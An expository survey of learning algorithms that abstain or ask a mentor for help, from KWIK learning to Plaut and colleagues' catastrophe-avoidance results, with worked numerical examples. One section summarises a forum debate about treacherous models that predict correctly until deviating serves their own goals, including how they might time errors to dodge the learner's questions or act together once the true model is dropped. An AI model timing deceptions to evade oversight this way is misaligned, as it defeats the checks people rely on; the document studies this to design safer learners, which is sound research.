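Li, Littman and Walsh call this rule the enumeration algorithm in *Knows What It Knows* (2008). It is one of the simplest methods in their KWIK framework, which is named after the paper. An opponent chooses the questions, and the learner either answers or outputs "I don't know". The learner sees the correct answer only when it doesn't answer. A run fails if the learner gives even one wrong answer, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" outputs must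 also be bounded.

Hidden outcomes are therefore no obstacle to the enumeration algorithm, since the outcome of a unanimous round would not remove anyone.

Li and colleagues give the example of a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who they are. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so an owner using the enumeration algorithm asks for the answer at most 89 times. An owner who memorised what happened with each group of customers might have to see all 1,024 groups.

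With some infinite pools, the learner needs to ask only a few times. Suppose each question is how far a given place lies from an unknown point on a map. The first answer puts the point on a circle, and the second narrows it down to at most two positions. A third answer, about a place that isn't in line with the first two, identifies the point. The learner can then answer every later question itself, so it never asks more than three times.

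Random variation in the answers makes learning much slower. By the formula in *Knows What It Knows*, the learner needs 738 flips to estimate a coin's chance of landing heads to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

The framework came out of research on agents that learn by acting. In another of the paper's examples, an agent wants the cheapest of three routes. It tries one and settles on cost estimates that fit everything it has seen but make the other two look more expensive. It then takes the same route forever, although one of the others is cheaper. An agent that works out which costs its data determine would notice that it doesn't know the cost of the cheaper route, and try it.

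### Fewer asks in return for a mistake

Any KWIK learner can become an ordinary learner with the same bound by guessing instead of asking. Converting an ordinary learner into a KWIK learner can increase the bound greatly. In the faulty-part pool of 1,024 advisors, a learner that always answers can limit itself to one mistake, but a learner that may never err has to ask about each part until it finds the faulty one, which can take 1,023 questions.

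Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use a pool of this kind to argue for allowing a few mistakes. Suppose there are 64 advisors and the learner may make one mistake. The learner can follow the majority if fewer than √64 = 8 advisors dissent, and ask for the answer otherwise. Each time it asks, it eliminates at least eight advisors. A mistake leaves fewer than eight, and the learner then acts only when they all agree. With N advisors, the learner asks at most 2√N times, or 16 times here.

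Lowering the threshold after each ask gives a better result. The learner starts with a budget of nine asks and follows the majority as long as the number of dissenters is at most one more than the number of asks left. At first, this allows up to ten dissenters. If the majority is wrong, at most ten advisors survive, and the learner can then act only when they all agree, using at most nine asks. If 11 or more dissent, the learner asks, which removes at least 11 advisors whichever side is right. The next ask removes at least ten, the one after that nine, and so on down to three. Since 11 + 10 + … + 3 = 63, only one of the 64 advisors is left after nine asks.

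Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give a formula for any number of mistakes. If the learner may make m mistakes, it can keep its asks and mistakes together to at most the largest t for which

C(t,0) + C(t,1) + … + C(t,m+1) ≤ N.

With 64 advisors and one mistake, t is 10, which is nine asks and the mistake. No deterministic rule can do better on pools like the rope pool, where each advisor names a different breaking weight. Subtracting m from t gives the number of asks:

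| Mistakes allowed | Asks, 64 advisors | Asks, 1,024 advisors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 9 | 43 |
| 2 | 5 | 16 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Allowing the first mistake saves far more asks than allowing any later one. With 1,024 advisors, it saves 980 asks, but a learner that can't survive a mistake still has to make them.

Sayedi and colleagues compare this to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With one egg, you have to try the floors one by one from the bottom. With two eggs and 100 floors, about 14 drops are enough, because you can skip floors until the first egg breaks.

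For pools with more structure, Zhang and Chaudhuri extend Littlestone's trees of questions to include asks, and use them to find the best rule for any pool. Allowing fewer mistakes can remove any limit on how many asks a learner needs. For example, if a machine has infinitely many parts and at most three are faulty, a learner allowed three mistakes never has to ask, but no number of asks is always enough for a learner allowed only two.

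In the spam filter example with 100 suspicious words, a learner that always answers makes at most 100 mistakes. Suppose instead that the learner must never make a mistake, and that it receives every possible email containing exactly 50 of the words, all of which turn out to be spam. When each email arrives, the perfect advisor's words could still be exactly the 50 missing from it, which would make that email legitimate and all the others spam. The learner therefore has to ask every time, about 10^29 times in total.

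Sayedi and colleagues give a rule for this kind of pool that needs very few questions. The learner keeps a list of uncertain words, which starts with 100. An email is spam if it contains a word already known to be bad, and legitimate if all its words are known to be harmless. Otherwise, the learner calls it spam if it contains two or more uncertain words, and asks whether it is spam if it contains only one. Each mistake shows that at least two uncertain words are harmless, and each question settles one. A learner that makes M mistakes therefore asks at most 100 − 2M questions, and M is never more than 50. If a mistake is worse than a question, this rule is better than always answering.

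### When the best advisor also errs

If the best advisor may make up to k mistakes, the learner can keep each advisor until its (k+1)th error and still act only when all the remaining advisors agree. The best advisor always stays, so the learner errs only when the best advisor does, at most k times.

In each ask, at least one remaining advisor is wrong. The other N−1 advisors can make at most k+1 errors each before they leave, and the best one makes at most k. The number of asks is therefore at most

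(N−1)(k+1) + k = N(k+1) − 1.

With 16 advisors and k = 3, the learner asks at most 63 times and makes at most three mistakes. Binomial weights would make up to 12 mistakes without asking.

Zhang and Chaudhuri prove that if the best advisor can err k times, no learner that guarantees fewer than k mistakes can have a bound on its asks, even if it answers partly at random. For example, if the pool is a single advisor that errs at most once, a learner that guarantees no mistakes has to ask in every round, because the advisor could err in any of them. A learner that tolerates more than k mistakes needs fewer asks. With 16 advisors and k = 3, a learner that tolerates five mistakes can keep the total of its asks and mistakes to at most 41.

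On yes/no questions, a round in which every advisor is wrong looks the same as one in which every advisor is right. Questions with more possible answers give some protection, since advisors that are all wrong may still disagree. This protection is weaker with language models, because Kim and colleagues found that they often give the same wrong answer.

### Imitating someone whose choices vary

A person may act differently on two occasions that look the same, so one unexpected action doesn't prove that a model of that person is wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore replace the list of survivors with probabilities. Their learner, the imitator, has a collection of models of a human demonstrator, who also serves as the mentor. Each model starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action,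 then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. At every step, it does the following:

1. Rank the models by weight.
2. Keep each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it, where α is a small number chosen in advance.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any kept model gives it, and take the action with that probability.
4. With the probability left over, let the demonstrator choose.

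Suppose the imitator keeps two models of a driver at a junction. One gives a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and the other gives each turn a 50% chance. The imitator turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%. If every kept model were certain of its answer, the method would be the unanimity rule.

As long as the imitator keeps the true model, it never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never does something the demonstrator would never do.

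α determines how likely the true model is to stay in the set. Let w be the true model's prior weight. The reciprocal of its posterior weight starts at 1/w and doesn't rise on average as the demonstrator acts. The probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α/w, by a standard inequality for such quantities. Any model with a weight of at least α stays in the set, so the true model stays forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is a thousandth of w, this bound is 99.9%.

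A smaller α is safer, but it means keeping more models and asking more often. With A possible actions, Cohen and colleagues prove that the cubes of the asking probabilities, added up over all time, have an expected total of at most

A(24/w + 12)/α³.

Because this bound is finite, the probability of asking shrinks towards zero. But with two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 10^−6, the bound is about 5 × 10^22, which is too high to be informative about a run of realistic length. The paper leaves open whether the dependence on α can be improved.

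In a small simulation, the imitator asked far less often. The demonstrator was a travel agent choosing restaurants for three fussy clients, who would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their tastes. The imitator had 531,441 models and used α = 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

Even with the true model in the set, the imitator can make an unlikely event more likely while it is learning. Suppose the demonstrator would take a risky action 1% of the time. The imitator might take it by itself with probability 1% and ask the demonstrator with probability 50%. Asking adds another 0.5%, for a total of 1.5%, and such increases can multiply over many steps. Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of any bad event, but it is very loose. With the same w and α and 1,000 steps, the limit is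 below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−3.6 billion).

### How often the imitator has to ask

michaelcohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, presented this work on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site. The post was about treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator correctly until a moment when a wrong prediction would serve their own goals. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano objected that the imitator might need far too many asks.

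His example resembles the single-dissenter sequence. One of N models is true. In most rounds, a single bad model disagrees with all the others. In one round, all the bad models propose the same catastrophic action and only the true model disagrees. The learner can't tell this round from the others in advance, so it has to ask every time. The number of times it asks grows in proportion to N, or to 1/w when the weights are unequal, where w is the true model's weight. If the true model is a long computer program whose weight halves with every extra bit, 1/w is astronomically large.

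The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy replied with a rule under which the learner asks far less often if treacherous models are rare. She assumes that the treacherous models have a combined prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has a prior weight of at least δ. The learner starts by discarding every model with a prior weight below δ. For a yes/no decision, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving models on each side. It follows the heavier side if the difference is more than ε or if all the surviving models agree, and asks otherwise. When the difference is more than ε, removing the treacherous models wouldn't change which side is heavier.

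While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This takes about log2(1/ε) questions. After that, each answer removes at least one model with a weight of δ or more, which can happen about ε/δ times. With a million equally weighted models, of which at most 1,000 are treacherous, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 questions instead of a million.

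Kosoy's rule requires asking less often because it allows ordinary mistakes. It sometimes follows a majority of honest but mistaken models, which she assumes is safe. Elsewhere in the thread, she points out that a series of actions could be dangerous even if each one came from a harmless model.

Christiano agreed that her argument settles the number of asks when the human always makes the same choice in the same situation. But he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2^100 or more. For models a trillion bits long, he wouldn't be surprised if the intended model took 100 more bits to describe than a treacherous one. michaelcohen thought the true model was probably simpler, since a treacherous model has to compute both the truth and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, because a short program can generate a longer one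 and then run it.

They also disagreed about how treacherous models would time their errors. michaelcohen expected many of them to choose the same few important moments, because no single model gains by using up the demonstrator's time for the benefit of the others. Asking the demonstrator once would then expose them all. Christiano answered that a competent model would avoid moments when the learner is likely to ask. He argued that if there are a billion such models and the learner can ask only a billion times, the learner should expect to lose at least as much as it would from the billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

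Another participant, evhub, suggested that treacherous models could behave perfectly until the true model dropped out of the set, and then all act at once. michaelcohen replied that this won't happen if α is low enough. Models gain no weight relative to the true one while they make exactly the same predictions, so they can't push it out of the set.

That reply requires the true model to be in the collection from the start. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption infeasible in many contexts, because a computer model of a person will never match the person exactly. They also can't offer general guidance on estimating w, which the programmers need in order to choose α. Watching the demonstrator for a while before acting is a partial remedy. If many models make wrong predictions during that time, the true model's weight rises quickly, and α can be larger.

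### Unusual questions among ordinary ones

Recent work studies a setting between random questions and questions chosen entirely by an opponent. Most questions come from a fixed distribution, but an opponent can insert others, and the learner never finds out which are which. One advisor or hypothesis is right about every question. The learner may abstain, which counts as an error on an ordinary question but not on an inserted one. A wrong answer always counts as an error.

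*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that knows the distribution of ordinary questions. It abstains if both possible outcomes would leave a lot of uncertainty about ordinary questions. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave more uncertainty if it were correct, so that a mistake removes much of the uncertainty. If a rope could break at any fraction of a kilogram, no rule that must always answer has a mistake bound. Over 10,000 rounds of this problem, the learner makes at most 32 mistakes and abstains on at most two ordinary questions on average.

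The guarantee is much weaker if the learner doesn't know the distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves that the total of mistakes and wrongful abstentions over T rounds can grow in proportion to √T, even for a pool with a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of 1. For 10,000 rounds, the construction has about 100 blocks of 100 questions. Within a block, each question is a random choice among about 100 options, only one of which has the answer yes. The ordinary questions are all in one randomly chosen block and the opponent inserts the rest, but the learner can't tell the blocks apart. If it abstains, there is a 1% chance that the question was ordinary and the abstention wrongful. If it answers no, there is about a 1% chance of a mistake until the yes option has come up in that block. Either way, the expected number of errors is on the order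 of 100.

Blanchard and colleagues show that the learner can choose how to divide its errors between mistakes and wrongful abstentions if the opponent must fix its insertions in advance. For a pool of dimension d and any exponent a with 0 ≤ a < 1, the learner can limit its mistakes to the order of T^a and its wrongful abstentions to the order of d·T^(1−a). For some pools, no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. With T = 10,000 and d = 1, ignoring constant factors, the learner can limit itself to about 100 of each, or to about ten mistakes and 1,000 wrongful abstentions. The same trade-off holds if the learner never sees the answer after abstaining.

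### When asking is unsafe

These bounds limit the number of questions but not when they come up. A mentor who needs a day to answer each question could spend almost three years answering 1,023 of them. Advisors are also most likely to disagree in unfamiliar situations, when there may be the least time to ask. A self-driving car that hands control to its passenger a second before a collision has followed the rule, but the passenger may not be able to prevent the crash.

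If no mentor is available, the learner needs a safe default action. Blanchard and colleagues give the example of a computer processor, which can guess which branch of a program will run next and start on it early, or abstain and wait to find out. Abstaining is safe here because it only causes a delay. But stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway can cause the accident it is meant to prevent, and a patient may die if a doctor withholds treatment until all the advisors agree. In the theory, these count as abstentions rather than mistakes, so a learner can make no counted mistakes and still do great harm.

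Kosoy's argument assumes that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, and she says this assumption "can and should be questioned". Christiano worries that many AI systems might stop and wait for help at the same time. People who relied on them would then lose them all at once, perhaps in an emergency.

A hostile advisor can also choose when the learner stops to ask the mentor, by disagreeing with the others. In the realizable setting, each bad advisor can do this only once, because the mentor's answer removes it. If the learner tolerates k errors per advisor, a single hostile advisor can force it to ask k+1 times, or 101 times when k = 100.

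Finally, the mentor may be wrong. If each of its answers has a 1% chance of being wrong, seven asks carry about a 7% risk of removing the perfect advisor, and 1,023 asks make its removal almost certain. The remaining advisors may then agree on wrong answers, and a learner that sees outcomes only when it asks won't notice. As with wrongly recorded outcomes, the learner can allow for up to r errors by the mentor, here by keeping each advisor until its (r+1)th apparent error. Every unanimous answer is then right, but the limit on the number of asks rises to N(r+1) − 1, and the learner still acts on up to r wrong answers from the mentor.

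## Asking a mentor and limiting the harm of each mistake

The unanimity rule prevents every mistake, but the learner may never stop asking if a rope could break at any fraction of a kilogram. Many of its questions hardly matter, because the chance that a real rope snaps rises gradually with the load, so wrongly accepting a load just above the safe limit adds very little risk. If the learner can tell when a mistake would be nearly harmless, it can ask only about the other cases.

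### Survival as a product

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues turn this idea into a method with a proof. In each round, the learner sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs over all rounds is the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether.

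The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality we observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who follows a fixed policy, a rule that gives one action for each input. This policy need not be optimal. A mistake is now a round in which the learner's action differs from the mentor's.

The learner's regret over T rounds, as Plaut and colleagues defined it when they presented the work at the ICML conference in 2025, is the expected value of

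log(mentor's chance of survival) − log(learner's chance of survival),

where both chances are products of payoffs on the inputs the learner meets. If the regret is 0.01, the learner's chance of survival is on average at least 99% of the mentor's. An earlier version of the paper subtracted the two chances without taking logarithms. That measure says little when the mentor is likely to fail, since the difference is then small even if the learner is certain to fail.

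The total regret must approach zero as T grows, which is much stricter than the usual requirement that the average regret per round approach zero. The share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor must also approach zero.

### Learning from similar inputs

A learner that asks rarely has to apply the mentor's answers to inputs it has not asked about. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume local generalization, which means that an action the mentor chose for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Let m(x) be the mentor's action on input x, and μ(x, a) the payoff of action a on that input. For any two inputs x and x′,

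|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a fixed number that the learner doesn't need to know.

Suppose the inputs are loads from 0 to 1 tonne, the mentor accepts every load up to some limit, and L is 1. A learner that copies the mentor's answer for a load that differs by one kilogram adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk in that round.

### Why a cap on harm is not enough

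Local generalization doesn't make every problem safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner either asks for help in a constant share of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even with a perfectly safe mentor. This holds even for random inputs that the learner knows in advance.

The proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the edges, and its risk rises towards the middle as steeply as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the opponent can flip a coin for each section to choose which action is safe throughout. The mentor's answer about one section therefore gives no information about any other.

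Suppose there are 100 million rounds, the learner asks 10,000 times, and L = 1. The opponent uses a million sections, so the learner asks no questions in at least 99% of them. It can only guess in those sections, and it is wrong in about half of their rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of one in four million, but after about 50 million wrong actions, the learner's chance of survival is 1 in 240,000.

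The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With too few sections, the learner could ask about each one. With as many sections as rounds, each wrong action would do so little harm that a learner that was wrong every time would still survive with a probability of about 61% or more. Plaut and colleagues multiply the number of questions by the number of rounds and use the square root of the product, as in this example.

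The opponent succeeds because the mentor could follow any of a huge number of unrelated policies. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a learner could learn if mistakes were harmless. Either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes an opponent can force, or it has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that an opponent can influence them but can't concentrate them in a tiny region.

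### Hedge with questions

The policies in the class are the learner's advisors, and the mentor's own policy is the perfect one. The learner gives each policy a weight, as in Hedge. If the class is infinite, it uses a finite set of policies that approximates the class closely. The version of the algorithm in Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, which the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published in 2026, works like this in each round:

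1. Draw a policy with probability proportional to its weight, and note the action it proposes.
2. Search a list of stored inputs for the nearest one on which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that input is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor, do what the mentor does, and store the input with the mentor's action. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. With a small fixed probability, find out the mentor's action in any case, and divide the weight of every policy that disagrees with it by e (about 2.7).

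The random questions in step 4 keep the number of mistakes low. Seeing the mentor's action in only a fraction p of rounds raises the limit on mistakes from d to d/p in expectation, just as random checks of outcomes do.

Steps 2 and 3 limit the harm of each mistake. The learner acts on its own only if the mentor took the same action on an input within distance ε, so local generalization limits the added risk to Lε. The actions have to match because a nearby input on which the mentor did something else is no evidence that the learner's proposed action is safe.

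The total added risk is therefore at most

Lε × (expected number of mistakes).

The number of questions in step 3 is also limited. Some of these questions prevent a mistake because the proposed action was wrong, and the limit on wrong proposals covers them. Among the questions where the proposed action was right, any two inputs with the same action must be more than ε apart, or the learner would have recognised the second one as familiar. If loads range from 0 to 1 tonne and ε is 10 kilograms, there can be at most 100 such inputs for each action.

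### What the rates give in one dimension

To balance the two kinds of question, Plaut and colleagues ask at random in about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) rounds and set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions of the input. If d is the dimension of the policy class, the total added risk is then of order

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

where σ measures how smooth the inputs are, and the term 1/σ disappears if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension. The logarithmic regret is at most this amount divided by the lowest payoff that any action can have, which must be above zero. The number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), and it also increases with d, 1/σ and the spread of the inputs. These formulas are for two possible actions. With more, the learner can run a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and both bounds grow in proportion to the number of actions.

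For a one-dimensional input such as the load on a rope, with L = 1 and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are roughly as follows:

| Rounds | Questions | Mistakes | Added risk per mistake | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10% of rounds) | 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 million | 1 million (1%) | 100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion (0.1%) | 1,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

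The learner makes more mistakes in longer games, but the harm per mistake falls faster than their number rises.

### Millions of harmless mistakes

If the opponent can choose every load exactly, the policies for the rope have no finite mistake bound. Plaut and colleagues show that the learner can still be safe by using a simpler method for one-dimensional inputs, without Hedge.

For 100 million rounds, the learner can divide the tonne into a million one-gram ranges. The first time a load falls within a range, the learner asks the mentor, then gives the same answer for every later load in that range. After 100 rounds in one range, it splits the range in half and treats each half as a new range. It asks the mentor at most five million times.

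An opponent can keep naming loads in the range that contains the mentor's limit, always on the opposite side of the limit from the load the learner asked about. The learner is then wrong in at least 99 million of the 100 million rounds. The first hundred mistakes together add at most 0.01% to the risk. Each split halves the width of the range, so the next hundred add at most 0.005%, the hundred after that 0.0025%, and so on. All the mistakes together add at most 0.02%.

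More generally, if the mentor's policy divides the line into K stretches with one action each, and the learner starts with g ranges per unit of length, the total added risk is at most 2LKT/g². For the rope, this bound is 0.04%, which is higher than necessary because the formula allows for K boundaries between stretches when there are only K − 1.

### When one mistake is enough

The same paper shows that even a few mistakes can be fatal without local generalization. Suppose any action other than the mentor's causes a catastrophe, so the learner must make no mistakes. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the mentor answers yes to those inside one interval and no to all others.

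This problem is easy under ordinary conditions, where the learner sees the mentor's answer after every round and its number of mistakes grows only with log T. But suppose again that there are 100 million rounds, 10,000 questions and a million sections, and that the mentor answers yes in only one section, chosen at random. The learner has at most a 1% chance of asking about that section. If it never does and answers no everywhere, about 100 inputs will fall in the yes section, and the first will be fatal. If it instead answers yes in a section it hasn't asked about, it has about a one-in-a-million chance of picking the right one. Its chance of survival is therefore at most about 1%, and Plaut and colleagues prove that with suitable numbers of sections this chance goes to zero as the game gets longer.

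The rope learner survived 99 million mistakes because each was nearly harmless, while here a single mistake ends the game. The method is therefore safe because it limits the harm of each mistake, and making few mistakes isn't enough without that limit. The number of mistakes still matters in the Hedge version, because the total risk is that number times the harm per mistake. In the proof with the million coin flips, each wrong action was also almost harmless, but the learner made too many of them.

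### Environments with no way back

In this model, the opponent chooses the inputs, and the learner's only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In most real tasks, the learner also has a task to complete, and its actions affect which situations it meets later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* covers this case using Markov decision processes, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probability of each possible next state. The learner can't reset the environment, and some states may be impossible to leave.

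Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between an action that leads to a high reward forever and one that leads to a low reward forever. A learner without help can't tell which is which, and its first choice is permanent. Many definitions of regret don't fully count this error because they compare the learner with a better policy only in the states the learner reaches. Once the learner is stuck with the low reward, every action is equally good, so its regret stops growing. Plaut and colleagues' definition compares the learner with a mentor who acts separately from the same starting state, so a learner that chose the wrong action falls further behind in every round.

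The algorithm stays the same. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state, so copying the mentor's action from a similar state changes those probabilities only slightly. Suppose the total added risk in the earlier model was 1%. Then in the new model, the learner's chance of being in any given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most about one percentage point. In the worst case, this lowers the learner's reward per round by about 1% of the maximum on average.

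In general, the regret over T rounds is at most T + 1 times the bound on total added risk in the earlier model. That bound shrinks to zero as T grows, so the average regret per round does too. With one-dimensional states and 100 million rounds, the learner falls short of the mentor by about a million units of reward out of a possible 100 million, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

Earlier guarantees for learners that ask for help in such environments assumed a finite number of states, so a learner with enough time could ask about every one. The new result allows infinitely many. It also works with other learning algorithms in place of Hedge, as long as they make few mistakes when mistakes are harmless. But it guarantees only a reward close to the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm by Kosoy could eventually reach the best possible reward with an imperfect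 mentor, if the mentor took only safe actions and sometimes took the best one.

### Mentors, distances and long runs

A learner that matches its mentor inherits the mentor's risk. If the mentor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, it is almost certain to cause one within 100 million rounds, and so is the learner. To keep the mentor's total risk over that period below 1%, its risk per round must be no more than about one in ten billion. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe.

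The mentor must also be consistent. A tired supervisor, or two supervisors with different habits, may give different answers to the same input, and then no fixed policy matches all the answers. A single slip can have lasting effects because the learner stores the wrong action and treats it as safe for similar inputs. Cohen and colleagues' imitator allows for a mentor whose choices vary, but it may need to ask far more questions.

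Local generalization depends on a good measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to place them far apart. The learner needs only the distance to the nearest relevant stored input, but that distance must be exact. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built yet. If a dangerous input looks familiar, the learner acts without asking, and there is no useful limit on the harm.

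The value of L matters for the same reason. The algorithm doesn't need L as an input, but the user can't work out the total risk without an estimate of it. If L were 1,000 instead of 1, the learner in the one-dimensional table would need 10^20 rounds, rather than 100 million, before the bound on total added risk fell to 1%.

Inputs with many dimensions are harder still, because far more of them can be unlike one another. Ignoring constants, reducing both the total added risk and the share of rounds with a question to 1% takes 10^8 rounds for one dimension, 10^12 for two and 10^44 for ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee would be useful for images only if they were described much more compactly. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

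Large policy classes also take too much computation. By the standard bound, approximating a class of dimension 10 to within one part in a million takes at most about 10^76 policies, and the learner has to keep a weight for each. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The guarantee also fails if the class doesn't contain the mentor's policy, and making the class larger to guard against this increases computation and mistakes.

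Total risk is guaranteed to go to zero as games get longer, but this doesn't mean that a learner becomes safer as a particular game goes on. For a longer game, the learner chooses a smaller ε at the start and asks more questions in total. For a game of only 10,000 rounds, the table gives a bound of around 10%, which is far too high for the risk of a catastrophe.

In one dimension, the user can improve on this by choosing a smaller ε than the standard formula gives. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the total added risk from about 10% to about 1% and adds at most about 1,000 questions for each action. In n dimensions, a tenfold reduction in ε can multiply the number of these questions by 10^n.

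All of this requires a mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a learner without one might learn from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has recovered from serious food poisoning is more careful with food. Their model doesn't yet include this kind of learning.
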